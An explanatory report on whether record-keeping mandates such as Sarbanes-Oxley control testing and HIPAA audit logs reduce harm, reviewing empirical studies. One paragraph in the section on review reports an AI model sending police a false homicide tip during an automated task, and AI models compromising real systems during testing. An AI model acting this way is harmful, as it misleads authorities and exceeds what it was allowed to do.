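# Do record-keeping mandates make regulated software safer, or mainly create paperwork?

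## What is a record-keeping mandate, and how could a record prevent harm?

A record-keeping mandate is a legal duty to create, keep or produce records about a system or an organisation's conduct. In the United States, hospitals must log activity in systems that hold patient data, listed companies must assess the checks on their accounting, and makers of medical devices must keep files on designs and complaints. Newer laws place similar duties on organisations that develop and use artificial intelligence. Legislators adopt these rules hoping to reduce fraud, privacy breaches and injuries, while critics reply that the rules mostly produce paperwork. Settling the dispute requires knowing whether the records exist, whether anyone reads them, and whether the harm or failure that the rule targets decreases.

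### Types of record

An event log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system or its users did. Hospitals call it an audit log. According to the US health department's *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017), an audit log typically includes each attempt to log on, successful or not, with the username, time and device. It also shows which files the user opened and which records the user created, read, edited or deleted.

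People write compliance documents, by contrast, to show that they have met a duty. Article 30 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires organisations to maintain a "record of processing", a register of what they do with personal data. According to Thomas Helbing's *Records of Processing Activities (Article 30 GDPR)*, the register includes who processes the data and why, whose data they are, who receives them, and how long the organisation keeps them.

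Design and change files record how a product was designed and later changed. The US federal *Quality Management System Regulation* (eCFR, 2024) requires makers of moderate- and high-risk medical devices, and of low-risk devices automated with software, to follow the design clause of ISO 13485, an international quality standard. That clause requires a manufacturer to keep a file for each type of device and record every later design change in it.

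The same regulation also requires a kind of incident file, which is a record of one thing that went wrong. When a complaint needs investigating, the manufacturer must write down the device's name and identifier, the date the complaint arrived, the complainant's contact details, the nature of the problem, any corrective action and any reply.

These records fail in different ways. An event log can be accurate and complete but go unread, while a register can be widely read but make the organisation look more orderly than it is.

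### The four regimes

Four bodies of law supply most of the evidence on whether such duties work.

- Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of a US listed company to assess its internal controls every year (internal controls are procedures meant to prevent or catch errors and fraud in the accounts) and requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment, though PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §7262* notes that smaller companies escape the auditor's check.
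- The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals and others that handle electronic patient data to "record and examine" activity in the systems that hold them.
- US medical device law requires manufacturers to keep design, production and complaint records and to notify the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), of complaints that meet set criteria.
- The GDPR makes organisations responsible for complying and for being able to demonstrate that they comply, which in practice, according to the EDPB's *Accountability*, guidance from the EU's board of data protection regulators, means documenting their practices and choices.

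### From record to safety

A record does nothing by itself. Someone has to behave differently because of it, and there are several ways in which that could happen.

People may behave better because they know that a system logs them. Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2013), in *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems*, tested this with a factorial survey, in which respondents react to invented scenarios whose details vary. Awareness of logging and of auditing were among the features that reduced respondents' stated intention to break access rules. Intentions are weak evidence of conduct, though, and evidence from tax provides a better test.

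Under a value added tax (VAT), a firm deducts the tax on its purchases, so it wants receipts from its suppliers, and each receipt documents a supplier's sale. Consumers have no such reason to ask for receipts. Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, used this difference in two randomised experiments in Chile (described in detail in J-PAL's *The Role of the VAT for Tax Enforcement*). In one, the tax authority sent 102,031 randomly chosen firms a letter warning that they were being monitored and could be audited, and compared them with 306,605 firms that got no letter. Median monthly VAT declarations rose by 7.6%, and the increase came from sales to consumers. Declared sales to other firms, where receipts existed, did not change, which suggests that firms had already been reporting those sales more honestly.

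In the other experiment, the authority told half of 5,600 small firms suspected of evasion that an audit was coming. The warned firms' suppliers became 4.3 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than the year before, from a base of 52%, while their customers' declarations did not change. Apparently the warned firms began to demand receipts. Because of delays and an earthquake, the authority eventually audited only about 27% of the sample, so the effect came mostly from the expectation of an audit. Deterrence can therefore work even if nobody reads a particular record. But J-PAL concludes that a paper trail gives firms no incentive to be honest where the risk of an audit is low.

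An organisation can also discover its own faults by writing things down. A team that must list the ways its product could fail may find one it had missed. In the 1990s, 14 US states required manufacturing plants to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing the risk from toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared about 31,000 plants across states and found that those under the requirement cut their toxic releases by more than the others did. The result is encouraging, but the plants reported their own releases, and the laws required planning as well as documents, so the difference cannot all be attributed to the writing.

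Records help investigators work out what happened after a failure, which benefits the next patient or customer. HHS lists forensic evidence among the uses of audit logs and warns that intruders or dishonest employees can hide what they did if they can alter the log. Incident files help investigators look across cases. A device maker that has already investigated a similar complaint may skip a new investigation, but it must record why, which means linking the two events in writing.

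Records give regulators proof. A European data protection authority can demand an organization's record of its data processing. Under the US device rules, a device is legally "adulterated" if its manufacturer fails to meet any applicable requirement, including record-keeping, and those responsible are exposed to regulatory action. An inspector can therefore act on a missing record without first proving that the device hurt anyone.

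The remaining route is review, in which somebody reads the records, spots misuse or a fault, and steps in. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 US restaurants whose tills already recorded every order, refund and cancelled sale under the server's name. Some servers stole by cancelling a sale after pocketing the cash, or by moving a paid-for drink onto another table's bill. Managers had no practical way to spot this in the records until the restaurants adopted software that flagged the most blatant cases in a weekly report. Identifiable theft then fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant, and the effect grew over the first three months. Managers seldom fired anyone, and most told staff about the new reports, so part of the apparent effect of review was deterrence.

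### The review route as a chain

For review to avert a harm, several things must all happen, and the chance of success is their product:

**chance that harm is averted = captured × kept × read in time × acted on**

Each factor is the probability that one step succeeds, given that the earlier steps succeeded. "Captured" is the chance that the system records the warning sign, and "kept" is the chance that the record survives. "Read in time" is the chance that a person or a program detects the sign while somebody can still prevent the harm. "Acted on" is the chance that detecting the sign leads to action that prevents the harm.

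Suppose a system captures 95% of warning signs and keeps 99% of those records, reviewers read 2% of the kept records in time, and half of those readings lead to effective action. If each of 1,000 preventable harms has one warning sign, the system captures 950 signs and keeps records of about 940. Reviewers read about 19 of them in time and prevent about nine harms, or 0.9%. These figures are illustrative, not measurements, but in this example reviewing more records in time could prevent far more harm than capturing or keeping more.

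| Case | Captured | Kept | Read in time | Acted on | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.9% |
| Perfect capture | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.0% |
| Every reading leads to effective action | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.9% |
| More reading | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 18.8% |

Raising the share of records read in time from 2% to 40% multiplies the harm averted by twenty, while perfect capture barely changes the result because capture was already nearly perfect. Yet capture and storage are the easiest steps for a law to specify. The HIPAA rule requires organisations to examine activity as well as record it, but HHS says the rule does not identify what information to collect from a log or how often to review the reports.

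A recent case shows that a recorded event can go unnoticed for weeks. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It had been set to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the event in its own test logs on 28 September. The evidence had been there for 72 days. The volume of records is one obstacle to reading them sooner. An earlier review of the company's cybersecurity tests covered more than 141,000 items, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

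The formula covers only review, so a log that nobody opens may still deter misuse. "Read in time" also differs from the share of all entries that somebody reads, because a reviewer with a good filter can look at 2% of a log and find far more than 2% of the misuse. The restaurant software, for example, drew attention to a few suspicious transactions among thousands.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

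Better records reveal more failures. The number of recorded failures is the true number multiplied by the share detected, and a mandate may change both. Suppose hospital staff improperly open patient files 100 times a year, and the hospital detects 30% of these cases. After it introduces better logs, staff become more careful and the true number drops to 60, but the hospital now detects 60% of them. The recorded number rises from 30 to 36, even though patients are safer.

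Florida's restaurant inspections show this effect. Inspectors there used a paper form with 55 broad categories until the state gave them handheld computers that prompted them with about 1,000 specific violations. Jin and Lee (2014), in *Inspection Technology, Detection, and Compliance*, reasoned that the first visit with the new device took restaurants by surprise, so their kitchens were about as clean as they would have been for a paper inspection. Recorded violations rose by 11.3% on that visit, which must reflect better detection, though the raw counts alone would have suggested that hygiene had got worse. Each later use of the device was associated with 5.4% fewer violations. Jin and Lee treat that figure as an upper limit on the effect of restaurants' own efforts, because inspectors may also have searched less hard once they expected cleaner kitchens. Outbreaks of foodborne disease also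 became less likely.

Counts can mislead in the other direction when a bad record has consequences for whoever keeps it. In late 1981, US workplace safety officers began checking plants' injury records to decide which plants to inspect. *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries* found that reported injury rates then fell by 5 to 14% among plants that could be subject to the checks. A plant could avoid an inspection by having fewer injuries or by recording fewer of them, and its records alone are not enough to tell which happened.

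The remedy is to measure harm from a different source. According to the trade publication ISHN, injury logs tend to become more complete after an inspection, so researchers studying randomly selected workplace inspections in California counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead. They found that inspections cut injury rates by 9% and the associated costs by 26%, according to the Department of Labor's review of the research (2014). The study tested inspections rather than record-keeping, but its method also applies to record-keeping mandates.

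The other difficulty is that researchers cannot see how the same organisations would have fared at the same time without the mandate. Pomeranz (2015), in *Impact Evaluation Methods in Public Economics*, calls this the counterfactual, and every study needs a substitute for it. Exempt organisations are often a poor substitute because they may be smaller, less risky, or different in other ways that affect the outcome regardless of the law. Economists call the resulting error selection bias.

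Randomly choosing who must comply would solve the problem, but legislators rarely do that, so researchers look for accidents in how a law took effect. A regression discontinuity study compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. If a duty applies only to companies above a certain size, those just above the cut-off should resemble those just below it, so the duty probably caused any jump in the outcome at that point. The Australian Treasury's *Quasi-experimental methods* gives two conditions: nobody must be able to manipulate which side they fall on, and the result holds only for cases near the cut-off. A company that deliberately stays small to avoid an audit violates the first condition.

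A difference-in-differences study compares changes over time in two groups. If improper access to patient files falls from 50 cases a year to 35 in hospitals under a new duty, and from 50 to 45 in hospitals without it, the estimated effect is a reduction of 10 cases a year (15 minus 5). This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the duty, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. The assumption was plausible in the restaurant study because the timing of each installation depended on the vendor's schedule, not on the level of theft. Pierce and colleagues also reassigned the start dates at random 60 times, and the false dates produced few significant effects, all smaller than the effect estimated with the real dates.

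Both designs can still mislead if the record-keeping duty makes the covered hospitals better at finding misuse. Even a flawless comparison would then give a precise estimate of the difference in detected misuse rather than in actual misuse.

### Evidence of safety and evidence of compliance

To show that a mandate improved safety, a study therefore has to find that harm fell against a credible comparison, in data that the mandate did not also change. Working logs, complete registers, risk assessments on file and favourable audit opinions are evidence only that an organisation did what the rule required. That evidence may matter a good deal to a court, but it is consistent with any level of harm. Producing it can even become the goal. Cunningham (2025), in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives on Sarbanes-Oxley, said that companies' internal controls had come to be "inadvertently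 designed for auditability".

Evidence that people use the records falls between the two, such as how soon a reviewer opens an alert, how many alerts lead to a correction, and whether a design changes after a run of complaints. These figures show that the chain is working, but not that fewer people are harmed. Even apparent outcomes need careful interpretation. When a company issues a restatement, a correction of accounts it has already published, investors learn of a real failure, but only because someone found the error.

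## Did Sarbanes-Oxley controls make company accounts more reliable?

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting failures at Enron, WorldCom and other companies cost thousands of shareholders their money. Section 404 was supposed to catch errors and fraud before they reached the published accounts, by requiring managers to assess their company's financial controls and, at some companies, an outside auditor to test them again. The evidence is stronger for the managers' assessments, which are also cheaper. Small companies' accounts seem to have become more reliable once managers had to make these assessments. Comparisons of companies near the legal thresholds mostly find no further gain in accuracy when an outside auditor tests the controls too, although the auditor's involvement may help in other ways.

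### Two rounds of testing

Under section 404(a), managers of every listed company work out where a significant error could enter the accounts, decide which control should catch it, write the control down and test whether staff follow it. For example, a company might require a second signature on payments above $50,000, and its testers would check a sample of those payments for both signatures.

Management then states in the annual report whether the controls were effective at the end of the financial year. Managers cannot call the controls effective if even one material weakness exists, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. Because the statement covers only the year-end date, a company that finds a weakness in March and repairs it by December may have nothing to report, according to *Enhancement of Emerging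 Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to narrow the attestation duty.

Section 404(b) requires a company's outside auditor to test the controls independently and publish an opinion on them. An adverse opinion means the auditor found them ineffective. Companies exempt from this requirement still need an ordinary audit of their accounts. In that audit, the auditor must understand the controls and tell management in writing about any material weakness found. The auditor does not have to test whether each control works and gives investors no opinion on the controls.

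The duties took effect at different times for different companies, and researchers later used these differences to form comparison groups. Companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) of at least $75 million have needed attestation since 2004. Smaller companies had to start management assessments in 2007, and Congress permanently excused them from attestation in 2010. In 2012 it excused most newly listed companies for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC also exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue and less than $700 million in float.

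### Where software comes in

Most figures reach a company's accounts through software, so the two-signature rule may be a few lines of code that block a payment until a second person approves it. Auditors can test an automated control much more cheaply than a manual one, because a program that handles one payment correctly should handle the next one the same way, unless someone alters the program or finds a way around it.

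Auditors therefore also test IT general controls, which govern who can access a system, how its programs are changed, and whether routine operations such as overnight processing run properly. If these controls are sound, an auditor can test the payment block once or twice instead of sampling payments from the whole year. If they are not, the auditor has less reason to trust any program that depends on them.

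Suppose that a retailer changes the program that books its revenue, so that a sale counts on the day of delivery instead of the day of the order. An auditor would typically expect to find records like these:

| Step | Record | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Numbered ticket with the reason for the change | A request from someone with authority over the accounts |
| Approval | Dated sign-off from the system's owner | A date earlier than the release |
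| Testing | Test cases and their results | Confirmation from a finance user that sales fell on the right days |
| Release | Event log entry with the time and user account | A different person from the one who wrote the code |
| Access | List of accounts that can alter the live program | No developers on the list |
| Operation | Log of overnight runs | A completed run, or a follow-up to any failure |

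A careful auditor starts from the system's log of releases and works back to the tickets, because a change that bypassed the process would have no ticket. The auditor usually checks a sample of the changes, which is much more likely to reveal repeated lapses than isolated abuses. If 40 of the retailer's 400 changes in a year skipped approval, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them about 93% of the time. If five changes skipped approval, the chance would be 28%. The sample would include a single fraudulent change about 6% of the time.

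The file can also be complete while the accounts are wrong. If the finance user misunderstood the accounting rule, every document in the table would be in order and the program would still book revenue on the wrong day. More generally, Cunningham testified to Congress that a company with weak controls can have clean accounts and that strong controls don't rule out misstatements.

### What the testing costs

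Auditors rarely bill separately for attestation, so its price has to be estimated. GAO followed 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022 and found that the median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, when some companies were paying their auditors to help prepare, and rose by another $47,000 the year after. In a statistical model that adjusted for revenue, 96 of these companies paid 19% more when they were subject to attestation. GAO calls the sample nongeneralizable, so the figures may not hold for US listed companies as a whole.

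The auditor's fee is about half of the expense for companies under both duties. In a survey covering roughly 2007 and 2008, which GAO also cites, 1,454 respondents reported average section 404 costs of $676,000 in audit fees, $434,000 in staff time, $208,000 for consultants and $83,000 in other costs. Smaller companies spend more relative to their assets, though less in total, because some of the work costs about the same at any company size.

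Some companies that pay for the work believe that documentation has grown for its own sake. A member of one company's audit committee (the board members who oversee the auditor) told GAO that the auditor's hours spent testing controls had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and the fees from about $900,000 to $3 million, though the company had not grown in proportion. The committee member blamed the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work. Others told GAO that PCAOB inspectors were finding more low-level issues and requiring more documents. PCAOB officials replied that neither the standard nor their inspection approach had changed since 2007.

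### Companies on either side of the line

The first strong test was Iliev (2010), *The effect of SOX section 404*, which compared US companies just above and below a $75 million public float after 2004, when those below it could delay compliance. Section 404 made reported earnings more conservative, meaning that companies became slower to book favourable figures. It also imposed real costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. More conservative earnings are a sign of more careful accounting, but they don't measure how many errors were avoided. The US companies below the line could delay both the managers' assessment and the auditor's attestation, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Iliev's second comparison came closer to testing attestation alone, because foreign companies with a float below $700 million could delay only the auditor's part.

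McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited took the comparison further, with data from 2004 to 2015 on companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million. As they explain on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they used a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity, a version of the cut-off method for cases where the line does not sort companies perfectly. Some companies below $75 million had attestation anyway, for instance because a company that has crossed the line stays covered until its float falls well below it. The method corrects for this by dividing one jump by another:

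**effect of attestation = jump in the outcome at the line ÷ jump in the share of companies with attestation**

If the restatement rate were one percentage point lower just above the line than just below it, and the share of companies with attestation were 50 points higher, the estimated effect of attestation would be to lower the restatement rate by two points.

The researchers found that audit fees were about 50% higher, and general overheads about 25% higher, for companies whose auditors attested to their controls. They found no improvement in reliability, measured by either restatements or abnormal accruals, which are accounting estimates that a company's ordinary business does not explain. Companies with only a management assessment disclosed control problems more often, and the researchers found no evidence that those disclosures were worse at predicting restatements.

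The 50% premium and GAO's 13% measure different things. GAO measured a single year's increase, for companies that had often begun paying for the work beforehand. McCallen and colleagues compared the full fees of very small companies, for which a fixed amount of extra auditing raises fees by a large percentage. The premium shrank in 2009 and 2010, then returned to roughly its early level from 2011, after regulators began examining more closely how auditors tested controls.

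A study can fail to find a benefit that exists, particularly when the outcome is rare. Suppose that 2.5% of companies restate each year and that a study has 1,000 annual observations on each side of the attestation threshold. If attestation prevented a fifth of restatements, there would be 20 instead of 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Better detection of errors could also hide a benefit, as with Florida's restaurant inspections.

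The same researchers later studied the opposite change, when the SEC released some companies from attestation in 2020. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, last revised 2024) compared changes at companies below the $100 million revenue limit with changes at companies just above it. Relative to the companies above the limit, the newly exempt companies reported no increase in material weaknesses, misstatements or abnormal accruals, and few of them chose to keep paying for the opinion. This is good evidence that removing attestation did no quick damage. Slow damage is harder to rule out, because companies often restate their accounts years after the error, and the exempt companies still had controls that auditors had recently tested.

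The case for managers' own assessments of controls comes mainly from companies that adopted them without an auditor's attestation. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* (2017) covered companies with a market value below $150 million. After the smallest of them came under section 404(a), their likelihood of a material misstatement and their use of discretionary accounting estimates both fell by more than at slightly larger companies that were already subject to attestation. However, the larger companies had begun complying with section 404 three years earlier and may have made their own gains then. The result supports the view that starting an assessment helps, but it is weaker evidence that an assessment works as well as an auditor's opinion.

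### What exemption may cost

The main evidence in favour of attestation concerns weaknesses that exempt companies never report. In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that operating performance was $719 million lower at companies that failed to fix their controls. They also estimated that a $935 million fall in market value would have come sooner if companies had disclosed the weaknesses. The sample included 5,302 exempt companies, according to the law blog Free Writings (2018).

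Adding the $719 million and the $935 million and comparing the total with the $388 million in fee savings would overstate the loss, because much of the $935 million is a transfer between investors. A delayed fall in share prices hurts people who buy at the inflated price but benefits those who sell to them. The $719 million is closer to a true loss and alone exceeds the fee savings, but it depends on an estimate of how many companies had weaknesses they did not disclose, which nobody can observe directly.

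These results may be consistent with the threshold studies, because Ge and colleagues measured company performance, while McCallen and colleagues measured whether accounts were correct. A company that tracks its inventory poorly may order the wrong goods all year and still report the right total after a count in December. In that case, the auditor's testing would help the business without reducing restatements. Ge and colleagues also studied exempt companies in general, many of them far smaller than those just under $75 million.

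*SOX after Ten Years*, a review of research on the whole act, concluded that the evidence did not support any verdict on its net costs or benefits. Later studies have made the effects clearer for small companies but hardly any clearer for large ones, because large companies have almost never been exempt and researchers have no comparable exempt group to compare them with.

### Whether the reports lead to repairs

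The SEC's figures show, by type of company, how often managers report weak controls and how often they continue to report them. The restatement rates in the last column are averages for 2014 to 2016 from an earlier SEC analysis, which GAO reproduces.

| Type of company | Must have attestation? | Reports a material weakness in a typical year | Has reported one four years running, to 2024 | Restates for a material error |
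|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated filer (float of $700 million or more) | Yes | 5% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Accelerated filer (mostly $75 million to $700 million) | Yes | 16% | 4% | 2.7% |
| Non-accelerated filer (mostly under $75 million) | No | 42% | 25% | 2.5% |

The smallest companies report weak controls more than twice as often as the middle group, yet they restate at about the same rate. The SEC's partial explanation is that many of them have little or no revenue, and such companies restate less often. More of their errors may also go undetected. Newly listed companies, which are also exempt, restated more often than any other group in the table, at 4% a year, but their age alone could explain that.

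The column on repeated weaknesses gives the most reason to doubt that documentation leads to repair. More than two-thirds of the smallest companies that reported weak controls in 2024 had also reported them in each of the three previous years. The share was about 30% among accelerated filers and about 11% among large accelerated filers. The small companies had assessed their controls, recorded the faults and told investors about them, but had not fixed them. An auditor's opinion might have pushed them to act. Many may have lacked the money or staff, since a two-person finance department cannot easily have different people make and approve payments.

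The total number of restatements is weak evidence of whether the controls made accounts more reliable. According to the data firm Ideagen Audit Analytics, whose figures GAO cites, restatements peaked in 2006 and again in 2021. The first peak came two years after larger companies began testing their controls, and some of those tests may have uncovered old mistakes. The second came largely from special purpose acquisition companies (shell companies that raise money to buy another business), many of which had to correct how they accounted for warrants and redeemable shares.

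### Whether the opinions give warning

After a company finds a serious error in its accounts, management usually reports that its controls were weak. This is to be expected, because auditing guidance treats a material restatement as a sign of weak controls. GAO reviewed 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, another sample that it calls nongeneralizable, and found that management cited ineffective controls in 93 of them. Companies exempt from attestation cited both ineffective controls and a material weakness in 73% of their cases, compared with 59% for companies subject to it.

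Investors need to know about weak controls before a misstatement becomes public, but auditors are much less likely to report them then than afterwards. GAO cites a study by Radu and Zanella (2023) of 106 larger US companies, half of which had restated their accounts between 2005 and 2018. Only 34% of the restating companies had received an adverse opinion on their controls during the period of the misstatement or the year before it. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which their auditors revised after the problem became public.

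The opinions did carry some information. Of the 53 companies that restated their accounts, 18 received adverse opinions, compared with 3 of the 53 with clean accounts. But half of this sample had restated, and only a few per cent of companies do so in an ordinary year. If 20 companies in every 1,000 had misstated their accounts, the same rates would produce adverse opinions for about 7 of them and about 55 of the other 980, so only about one adverse opinion in nine would go to a company with a misstatement. The other eight would not all be mistakes by the auditor, because a material weakness means that a serious error could go undetected, and sometimes there is no such error.

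Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, found a similar pattern among companies whose restatements they could trace to weak controls. Only a minority of these companies had acknowledged the weaknesses while the misstatements were going on, and that minority shrank over time.

Auditors' reports of material weaknesses also gave some warning of fraud, but not in most cases. GAO cites research by Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017), who examined 127 cases of fraud and found that auditors had reported a material weakness beforehand in 36 (28%). Companies with such reports were more likely to have a fraud come to light within three years. Control tests cannot detect some frauds, because a chief financial officer who orders a false entry, for example, can make sure that it has all the usual approvals. In a 2024 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud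 Examiners, also cited by GAO, overriding existing controls was the main contributor in 19% of cases.

Security breaches provide a rough test of how section 404 works for software. Research that matched publicly reported breaches with companies' section 404 results found adverse opinions on controls in all of the credit card breaches and about a third of the breaches by insiders. In cases involving a portable device, 88% of the opinions had rated the controls effective. The opinions were also poor at identifying the weaknesses behind accidental disclosures, hacking and malware. Much of this follows from what auditors examine under section 404. Testing who can alter the accounting system is somewhat relevant to breaches by insiders but has little relevance to lost laptops.

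In the same research, an adverse opinion from the auditor was associated with about 8.5% more breaches, while management's own reports of a material weakness showed no association with breaches. This is some evidence for outside testing, and it is more relevant to software than the restatement studies are. *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, lists technology-related controls among the common areas of material weakness.

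### The 2026 proposal to exempt most companies

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to raise the public float at which a company needs auditor attestation from $75 million to $2 billion. The requirement would apply only to companies that had stayed above the new threshold for two consecutive years and had been public for at least five. About 81% of the domestic companies the SEC analysed would then not be required to get an attestation. By the SEC's count, 1,596 companies would become exempt, about 60% of those now subject to the requirement. They would all still have to carry out the management assessment.

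The SEC argues that most of investors' money would keep its present protection, because the companies remaining under the full rules account for 93.5% of the market's public float. It estimates that the whole proposal, which also cuts other disclosures, would save a net total of about $1.9 billion a year, and it expects lower costs to encourage more companies to go public and stay public. It adds that the newly exempt companies would be larger and more established than those exempt today, and that analysts and the press watch many of them closely. It also notes that any company could still choose to buy an auditor's opinion on its controls. Fewer than 6% of exempt companies did so in 2024. The SEC concedes that its plan would probably make some financial statements less reliable.

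George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but opposes the plan as drafted. Georgiev (2026) objects to judging it by share of market value, since the existing rules protect investors in each company, not across a portfolio. The letter's strongest argument is against the five-year exemption, which has no upper size limit. GE Vernova, an energy company with a public float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees, would lose its attestation requirement because it separated from General Electric too recently. GE HealthCare and Reddit would also be exempt. All three already have auditors' opinions on their controls, so the exemption would not save them the cost of getting started.

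Audit firms also object to the five-year rule, arguing that increasingly complex technology makes independent testing more valuable (Center for Audit Quality, *Comment Letter to the SEC on Simplification of Filer Status*, 2026). They have a financial interest, since they earn the fees that the proposal would remove. But they have some support from the Center's advisory council of audit committee members, whose companies pay those fees. The council said in a letter that the proposal might extend relief too broadly (Center for Audit Quality, 2026).

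The research supports the SEC less than it may seem to. The studies that found no benefit from attestation looked at companies with around $75 million in float or $100 million in revenue, and their results may not hold for much larger ones. Of the 1,596 companies that would become exempt, 964 are now in the top category, which has a float threshold of $700 million. The auditor's fee is a smaller burden for companies of that size, and an undetected error could cost their investors far more. But they also report weak controls much less often, so there may be less for an auditor to find. The SEC warns that much of the research dates from the 2000s and that changes in auditing since then may have reduced both the costs and the benefits.

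The SEC took comments for 60 days, into July 2026. At the end of October it had not adopted the rule, and opponents were still urging it to withdraw it. If the SEC adopts the rule, researchers will be able to use the $2 billion threshold to compare large companies with and without attestation for the first time, unless many companies deliberately stay just below it.

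## Do hospital audit logs protect patient records?

Hospital software records nearly every time someone opens a patient's file. These audit logs can protect patients if the hospital responds to what they show. In a trial at one hospital, staff who snooped and were emailed about it the same night almost never snooped again. But many hospitals have looked at their logs mainly after a patient complained, and federal regulators have seldom checked whether hospitals look at them at all. Snooping also affects only a very small share of the people whose health records are exposed each year, because hackers take records by the million.

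### The duty to log and the duty to review

The HIPAA Security Rule (*Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*) requires organizations to record and examine activity as a technical safeguard (45 CFR 164.312(b)). It also requires them to "regularly review" audit logs, access reports and reports of security incidents as an administrative safeguard (45 CFR 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D)).

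The first duty mostly concerns what the software can do, so a hospital can meet much of it by buying a records system and turning on logging. The second depends on staff continuing to do the work for as long as the hospital is open. A hospital could meet the first and neglect the second for years, and an inspector who checked only the software would not notice.

Neighbouring clauses require organisations to give every user a unique name or number, so that each log entry can be traced to one person. Organisations must also respond to suspected security incidents and punish staff who break their security policies. All of these measures are "required". Others, such as monitoring log-in attempts, are only "addressable", which means an organisation may use an alternative if it documents why the measure would not be reasonable.

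The rule sets no review frequency, sample size or deadline for following up an alert. It lets each organisation take account of its size, costs and risks.

Audit logs are also difficult to review because an entry may not show why someone opened a record. An entry might show that an emergency clerk's account opened a patient's summary screen at 14:32 from terminal 7. It would look the same whether the clerk was registering an ambulance patient or was curious about a neighbour.

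### The email-warning trial

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) tested what happens when a hospital responds quickly to its log. Between January and July 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees, all professional medical staff. Each had opened, without permission, the record of a patient they were not treating.

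The hospital emailed 219 of the employees that night. The email said that the employee had opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access is a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. The hospital disciplined all the offenders, but only after the trial ended.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
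| Further improper accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Average improper accesses per employee, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

The same system logged and flagged all 444 employees, so the log cannot explain the difference between the groups. The groups differed in whether the hospital emailed them a warning. When it took no action, two in five employees offended again, even though it had a perfect record of the offence. The email apparently prevented about 143 further intrusions for every 100 employees warned (95% confidence interval 101 to 185).

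The trial can't show how much the log alone deters staff, because there was no group of staff working without one. The email also couldn't prevent the first offence, because it arrived after the employee had seen the file.

Of the 326 further accesses by unwarned staff, 313 involved the same patient as the first access, so these employees were mostly following one person's case rather than browsing. Someone with that motive may stop once they learn that the hospital has noticed. A warning might have much less effect on an employee who sells records, who has more reason to continue or to hide it better. Speed probably mattered too, since 88 of the repeat accesses came within ten days of the first. A monthly review would have been too late to prevent many of them.

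The email may have worked by making punishment seem more likely. Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019), in *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, surveyed 303 staff at a medical centre in Taiwan and found that those who thought punishment more certain or more severe reported a stronger intention to follow the privacy policy. The survey is weaker evidence than the trial because it measured intentions and covered only units willing to take part.

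There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures. The trial covered one hospital for seven months. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records, and so had a commercial interest in the result. The paper calls the trial "nonrandomized" but says the warned employees were "randomly selected", and it doesn't explain the contradiction. If the selection was not random, the two groups may have differed from the start, although a modest difference could hardly explain a gap between 2% and 40%.

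The paper's account of its statistics also describes a comparison of Medicaid costs at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, which has nothing to do with the trial and looks like text left over from another study. The main counts are at least consistent, since 225 first offences and 326 further ones do average 2.45 per employee.

The study used the same monitoring system to select the employees and to measure the outcome, so a warned employee who went back to the file under a colleague's login would have been counted as having stopped.

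### Why most alerts are false

To send such an email, a hospital first has to find the improper accesses, and these are very rare compared with the legitimate ones. Suppose that a large hospital group logs a million accesses a day, of which 20 are improper. Its software flags 90% of the improper accesses and wrongly flags 1% of the proper ones. That sounds like a good detector, but it produces 18 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones:

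**share of alerts that are real = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts) = 18 ÷ 10,018 ≈ 0.2%**

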